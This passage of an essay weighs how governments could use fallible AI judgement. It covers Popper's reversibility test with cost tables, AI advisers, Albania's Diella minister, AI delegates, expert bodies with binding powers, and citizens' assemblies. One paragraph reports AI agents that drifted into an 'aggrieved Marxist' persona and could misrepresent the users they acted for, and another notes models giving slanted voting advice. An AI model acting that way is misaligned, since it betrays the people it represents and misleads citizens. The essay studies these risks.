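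Dahl can reply that guardians have victims too. If the collective is wrong about one decision in a thousand, the people it harms will need a way to stop it, and an uncontrolled ruler gives them none. Pettit's view supports the same reply. Rost adds that someone has to establish that the collective's results are better. If only the collective can tell whether the measures of success are good, the defender's figure of 450 deaths comes from the system whose right to rule is in dispute.

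Donahue's argument is the hardest to defend, because a people's moral record is little comfort to someone whose child has drowned. Lechterman's concern about alienation faces the same difficulty. Donahue could reply that a people needs to make some, but not all, important decisions for itself.

All of them can also object that the defender compares AI rule with a government that gets no help from AI. An elected government could ask the collective for advice and keep the final decision. If that advice led it to prevent 400 of the 450 deaths, the defender could cite only the other 50 as a reason to give the collective binding power.

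## How could governments use AI judgement that is good but fallible?

Governments could let AI systems advise officials and citizens, give them binding power over a narrow subject, require several systems to agree, or supply AI analysis to citizens' assemblies. Each arrangement catches some mistakes and misses others, and all of them are safer where people can notice and reverse mistakes. Albania gave an AI system the title of minister in September 2025, but a year later it was still unclear what the system did.

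### Popper's test

In *The Open Society and Its Enemies* (1945), the philosopher Karl Popper argued that Plato was wrong to ask who should rule. Popper thought that rulers would often be mediocre, so he asked how to organise institutions to keep bad or incompetent rulers from doing too much damage. He valued democracy mainly because it lets people remove a government without bloodshed. He also preferred small reforms to grand plans, because it is easier to trace a bad result to a small change.

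The physicist David Deutsch later turned this into a test that judges political institutions by how easily people can detect a bad ruler or policy and remove it without violence. A clumsy parliament could pass this test while an AI authority that was right 99% of the time failed it. But the test ignores how often mistakes happen, so a government that adopted a disastrous policy every year and repealed it the next would do well on it.

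### When reversing mistakes beats avoiding them

Suppose a bad policy does £10 million of harm a year for 20 years unless someone reverses it. An AI authority that never reverses its decisions is wrong 1% of the time. An elected government is wrong 3% of the time, but it discovers 90% of its mistakes after two years and spends £10 million repealing each of those. A mistake therefore costs £30 million if the government reverses it and £200 million if nobody does.

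| Process | Mistakes in 1,000 decisions | Mistakes reversed | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI authority without reversal | 10 | 0 | £2.00 billion |
| Elected government with reversal | 30 | 27 | £1.41 billion |
| AI authority with reversal | 10 | 9 | £0.47 billion |

The elected government does better than the AI authority without reversal, even though it makes three times as many mistakes. In general, the expected cost of a decision is

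$$p\,[\,d(ht+c)+(1-d)hT\,]$$

Here $p$ is the error rate, $d$ the share of mistakes that someone finds and reverses, $h$ the harm per year, $t$ the years before reversal, $c$ the cost of repeal, and $T$ the years a policy lasts if nobody reverses it.

The government loses its advantage if it finds fewer than about 78% of its mistakes, if it takes more than about 4.2 years to find them, or if the AI authority's error rate falls below about 0.7%. Officials will sometimes repeal good policies too. If each wrongful repeal costs £30 million, the government also loses its advantage once it repeals more than about 2% of its good policies.

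The cheapest process in the table is the accurate one with reversal, so the example supports keeping the power to reverse decisions, not leaving them to less accurate people. A defender of AI rule could accept this and let the AI authority reverse its own mistakes. That would work for a railway that ran over budget. But in the districts whose seasonal workers the authority had barred, it would never get the results that could show it was wrong, so somebody outside the authority also needs the power to reverse its decisions.

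### Decisions that nobody can undo

If every mistake did its full £200 million of harm immediately, reversing it would save nothing. The elected government's 30 mistakes would cost £6 billion, plus any spending on repeal, while the AI authority's ten would cost £2 billion. Greater accuracy is therefore most valuable for irreversible decisions, such as starting a war, but governments make too few of these to test whether the 1% figure applies.

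A government can sometimes look for mistakes before it acts. Suppose it is deciding whether to flood a valley for a reservoir, which would gain £100 million if future demand for water is high enough and lose £200 million if it isn't. An AI adviser is 80% sure that demand will be high enough, so building now has an expected benefit of £40 million. Waiting a year would cost £5 million and settle the question. The government would then build only if demand will be high enough, which raises the expected benefit to £75 million. Building at once is better only if the adviser is more than 97.5% sure and its confidence is well calibrated.

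Waiting doesn't help if the government learns nothing in the meantime, and in a pandemic the delay itself may do irreversible harm. Many decisions are also only partly reversible. Australia's Robodebt scheme, which began in 2015 and used simple automation rather than AI, assumed that welfare recipients had earned their annual income evenly through the year. It sent unlawful debt demands to hundreds of thousands of people. The government took about four years to abandon the method, and although it eventually refunded the money, it couldn't undo the distress.

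### AI advisers for officials

An AI adviser can catch mistakes officials make because they lack information or reason poorly, such as writing a clause in a housing bill that contradicts an older law. It costs little, and officials can reject bad advice. But it won't catch a mistake it shares with them, and it can't stop a minister who understands the advice and ignores it to win votes.

Legislators already use AI this way. In *Building Political Superintelligence*, Hall reports that a member of the US Congress told him Claude was invaluable for outlining legislation. The United Arab Emirates announced in 2025 that it would use AI to help draft and revise its laws. In 2023, the city council of Porto Alegre in Brazil unanimously passed a law about stolen water meters, and its sponsor revealed afterwards that ChatGPT had written it. The law seems to have been harmless, but the councillors made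 the final decision without knowing they had an AI draft to check.

Critics worry that officials will come to treat AI advice as authoritative. Lange fears that people will assume an AI system has already considered everything, and Uyar describes officials who find it comfortable to leave hard decisions to a machine. Fear of blame could make even an official who knows the system is fallible defer to it. Suppose she expects four times as much blame for wrongly overruling the AI as for wrongly following it. If she cares only about avoiding blame, she will overrule it only when she is more than 80% sure that it is wrong, so if she is 70% sure, she will still follow its advice.

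A government could reduce this pressure by asking officials to justify following the advice as well as rejecting it. It could also ask them to record their own view before they see the system's, which would help them keep the skills that constant deference can erode. Both measures take time, and officials may learn to fill in the forms without thinking.

### Albania's AI minister

Diella began in January 2025 as a chatbot that helped Albanians use the government's online services. Prime Minister Edi Rama then gave it the title of minister and a role in awarding government contracts. He promised tenders completely free of corruption. But he said the government was not delegating final decisions to Diella, according to El País' *Albania, el laboratorio de Europa en el que la IA combate* (2026). Opposition politicians asked who the police would arrest if the system made a mistake or facilitated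 fraud.

Prosecutors later accused senior officials at AKSHI, the state agency that developed and runs Diella, of rigging tenders for bribes. IntelliNews' *Agency behind Albania's AI minister faces corruption investigation* (2026) reported in August 2026 that prosecutors had charged the agency's director and deputy director but nobody had yet been indicted. The contract to develop Diella was not among the suspect tenders. El País (Uruguay)'s *Ministra albanesa creada con IA para combatir la corrupción* (2026) adds that there was no sign that anyone had misused the platform itself.

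No court has yet tested these allegations, and they are not evidence that Diella judged tenders badly, and it may not have judged any. According to the same article in El País (Uruguay), an investigation published by the Balkan Investigative Reporting Network in September 2026 found that Diella's role in tenders was still unclear. The head of Albania's procurement agency said the project was still in development and that its managers had only just finished writing the technical specifications.

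The case illustrates that using software to award contracts doesn't rule out nepotism, because people still choose the data, write the instructions and decide what each contract requires. If a corrupt official wrote a specification that only his cousin's company could meet, an AI system that compared the bids perfectly would choose that company.

In October 2026, Albania's Constitutional Court rejected a request from 39 opposition members of parliament to annul the decrees behind Diella's appointment. The reasons it published in November made Diella sound much less like a minister. The court described it as a data-processing platform with no legal personality or ability to act independently, according to Radio Nacional's *Rrëzimi i kërkesës për shfuqizimin e "Diellës", Kushtetuesja zbardh vendimin* (2026). *Kushtetuesja rrëzon kërkesën për shfuqizimin e dekreteve për ministren virtuale* (2026)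 reports that two judges dissented and would have struck down the provisions.

The court also said that AI can't create, transfer or replace public powers. The official or body that holds a power by law always remains responsible for it, and can't use technology to avoid that responsibility. This might make officials less willing to blame an AI system's advice for their decisions. But El País (Uruguay) says the government never named a particular person as legally responsible for Diella's decisions, so it isn't clear who would be accountable for a bad one.

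In Albeu's *After “Diella,” “Gjoni” is created*, Rama has since announced a second AI system for procurement and said that anyone with concerns will be able to check the process by hand. That would be an improvement by Popper's test, as long as a losing bidder who finds a mistake can get the result changed.

### AI advisers for citizens

Hall, a political economist, wants much more AI judgement in politics. He uses "political superintelligence" to mean tools that help citizens, representatives and institutions understand events, weigh trade-offs and contest power, not a machine that solves politics. He accepts that no amount of intelligence can remove conflicts of values.

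His most ambitious proposal is to give each citizen an AI delegate. It would follow council meetings, submit comments on proposed rules, claim benefits the citizen had missed and suggest how to vote. Politicians can currently neglect voters' interests because few people have time to watch them. A delegate that checked every vote could catch a representative who promised to protect a local hospital and then voted to close it.

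Hall's own research gives reasons for caution. In Japan, AI models advised left-wing voters to support the Communist Party, apparently because they could read plenty of material on the party's website but little from established newspapers. In another experiment, an AI system matched professional advisers' recommendations on shareholder votes quite well, but small changes in a proposal's wording easily reversed its advice. Agents that did repetitive, grinding work became more likely to adopt the persona of an aggrieved Marxist, so they could misrepresent a conservative they were acting for.

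These faults would be harder to notice if everyone's delegate ran on the same model. A million citizens could receive the same slanted advice, and their agreement would look like public opinion. Delegates also depend on the companies that supply them. Hall asks what a delegate would do if its user wanted to complain about the company that built its model. He proposes trials in low-stakes settings such as school boards, tools that detect when a delegate's values drift, and verifiable guarantees that it follows its user and not the company.

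Forethought's *Design Sketches* (2025) proposes a less direct role for AI, which is to help people work out whom and what to trust. Forethought, a research organisation, describes five tools:

- **Community notes for everything** would attach context to misleading claims anywhere on the internet, if readers across the political spectrum were likely to find it helpful.
- **Rhetoric highlighting** would flag persuasive but misleading sentences and sources that an author had misrepresented.
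- **Reliability tracking** would score public figures on their factual claims, predictions and promises.
- **Epistemic virtue evals** would test AI systems for faults such as bias, overconfidence and flattery.
- **Provenance tracing** would follow a claim back through its citations to the original evidence.

An official who receives a lobby group's report could use these tools to check whether a cited study supports the group's claim and whether the group's past forecasts came true. The tools could also help people choose an AI adviser.

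Forethought thinks early versions are mostly feasible with existing technology. It estimated that a note on a social media post would cost 1 to 10 cents at late-2025 prices. Checking an hour's reading sentence by sentence would cost at least $1 and perhaps hundreds of dollars. That is too much for most readers but could be worthwhile for a bill that affects millions.

The social obstacles may be greater. Forethought expects unreliable public figures to attack their ratings and perhaps build rival tools, and notes that raters could face lawsuits. Notes also need broad agreement to appear, so one that corrects a claim a party badly wants to believe may never win enough support from that party's voters. The tool would therefore be better at catching mistakes that nobody is attached to than mistakes that divide a country.

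### Binding power in a narrow domain

Central banks are the usual model for giving experts limited power. The British government gave the Bank of England control of interest rates in 1997. The government still sets the inflation target, currently 2%. If inflation misses the target by more than one percentage point, the Bank's governor must explain why in a public letter.

Giving experts binding power can prevent a mistake that advice can't, because a politician who wants a boom before an election can't cut interest rates against their judgement. However, voters lose direct control over each decision. A clear target also makes some failures obvious. When British inflation reached 11.1% in October 2022, everyone could see that the Bank of England had missed its target. But people can't tell from a target whether a policy is causing harm that the target doesn't measure, such as unaffordable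 housing, or whether the target itself was a bad choice.

An AI system could set interest rates under similar rules, because officials could change a bad rate at the next meeting. But the limits on its power would have to stay in place even if it performed well, since Rost expects parliaments to give a successful system more and more work.

The philosopher Anne Jeffrey defends a stronger version of expert rule in *Limited Epistocracy and Political Inclusion*, though her argument is about human institutions, not AI. Under "limited epistocracy", an institution would rule only on the subject of its expertise, which must not be mainly political. It must have the best available knowledge of that subject, which non-experts couldn't work out for themselves. People must have reason to believe the institution, and its decisions must be binding, with punishment for those who disobey.

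This partly avoids the problem of finding the right rulers. Scientists already have standards for recognising a good epidemiologist, and Jeffrey thinks the public generally accepts those standards, whereas people disagree about who the moral experts are. She also argues that expert institutions act quickly in emergencies and would easily outperform elected officials advised by experts.

One of her examples is Hurricane Katrina in 2005, after which critics blamed an inexperienced disaster chief and local leaders who were slow to declare an emergency. She suggests merging America's disaster agency with its weather service, so that a forecast would trigger emergency powers automatically. This might have sped up the evacuation of New Orleans, which the mayor made mandatory only a day before the storm arrived. But Louisiana's governor had declared an emergency three days before landfall, and the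 president had done so two days before. Much of what went wrong happened later, and an earlier trigger wouldn't have prevented it.

Her example of the World Trade Organization's ruling on the European Union's ban on seal products is also less helpful than it looks. She treats the ruling as a binding decision by experts, but the case depended heavily on a moral judgement and an elected parliament's decision. European legislators had already passed the ban, and the organisation's judges accepted its aim on grounds of public morals, while criticising some of its exceptions.

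Jeffrey's main safeguard is for an expert institution to give citizens several options. During an epidemic, it might let nurses choose between vaccination, daily tests and work away from patients. People could then act for their own reasons, and officials might learn from their choices. But the institution would still write the list, and a nurse who objected to all three would have to accept one.

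The source of the institution's authority matters most. The Bank of England has its powers because Parliament granted them, and Parliament can take them back. Jeffrey suggests that an expert institution's decisions could bind people even if elected officials hadn't approved them, and that fellow experts could choose its leaders. This would protect it from a president who wanted to put an unqualified friend in charge. But it would also make a mistaken institution harder to remove, which is a serious drawback by Popper's test. The drawback would be greater for AI, because there is no long-established profession that could certify an AI system as fit to run disaster relief and dismiss it if it wasn't.

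### Several systems that must agree

A government could require several separately built AI systems to approve a measure before adopting it. Suppose three systems each approve 5% of bad measures and reject 5% of good ones. If their errors are independent, all three will approve only 1 bad measure in 8,000, but the rule will also block about 14% of good ones. If the systems tend to make the same errors, more bad measures will pass.

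Systems built separately can still make the same errors. In 1986, the computer scientists John Knight and Nancy Leveson reported an experiment in which students at two universities independently wrote 27 versions of the same missile-defence program. The versions failed on the same inputs much more often than they would have if their errors had been independent. AI systems from different companies have a similar problem, so a government might gain more from a system with its own source of data, such as hospital inspections, than from another company's model.

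Requiring AI systems to agree before a government acts is most useful when doing nothing is safe. A decision to demolish a historic building, for example, can wait another year. In a flood, the requirement is dangerous because the systems might still be disagreeing about the evacuation route when the roads go under water. One solution is for people to review the decision by a set deadline when the systems disagree, instead of letting disagreement block it.

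If the systems also have to negotiate, the process may become a burden. When Hall asked a group of AI agents with different goals to govern themselves, their constitution grew from under 200 words to nearly 10,000, while they did almost nothing of substance.

### Citizens' assemblies that use AI analysis

A citizens' assembly brings together randomly chosen people to study an issue, hear opposing arguments and make recommendations. Ireland's assembly of 99 citizens and a chairwoman spent five weekends on the country's abortion law in 2016 and 2017. It recommended reform, and voters approved a constitutional change in a 2018 referendum.

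AI could help members deal with more evidence. *Democracy in the Era of Artificial Intelligence* (Pournaras, Majumdar and colleagues, 2026) describes several designs for this. One assistant would check facts, summarise feedback, find contradictions, help people build arguments and explain its conclusions. Another would translate official language into plain words and help people turn their experiences into arguments, since debates tend to favour those who already know how to argue. AI can also help a group find a statement that most members accept. In a 2024 experiment by Google DeepMind researchers, participants preferred an AI system's draft to a human mediator's 56% of the time.

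This arrangement lets members catch value judgements that experts have presented as calculations. If an AI system recommends a carbon tax, members can ask how much weight it gave to future generations and decide whether they agree. Pournaras and colleagues argue that no established science determines what a society should optimise, and that discussion can produce solutions that neither the participants nor an AI system had at the start.

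Assemblies are weaker at catching factual errors that appear in all their briefings. They can also miss small groups. If 2% of a country's people use wheelchairs, a random assembly of 99 has about a 14% chance of including none of them. An AI summary of 10,000 public comments could make up for this by highlighting a problem with ramps, or make it worse by leaving out a complaint that only 12 people mentioned.

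An assembly's main drawback is that it takes time, so it can't respond to a bank run. For slower decisions, organisers could test the AI's influence by giving some groups of members its analysis and others only human briefings. If the groups reached different conclusions, the whole assembly could examine why before it voted.
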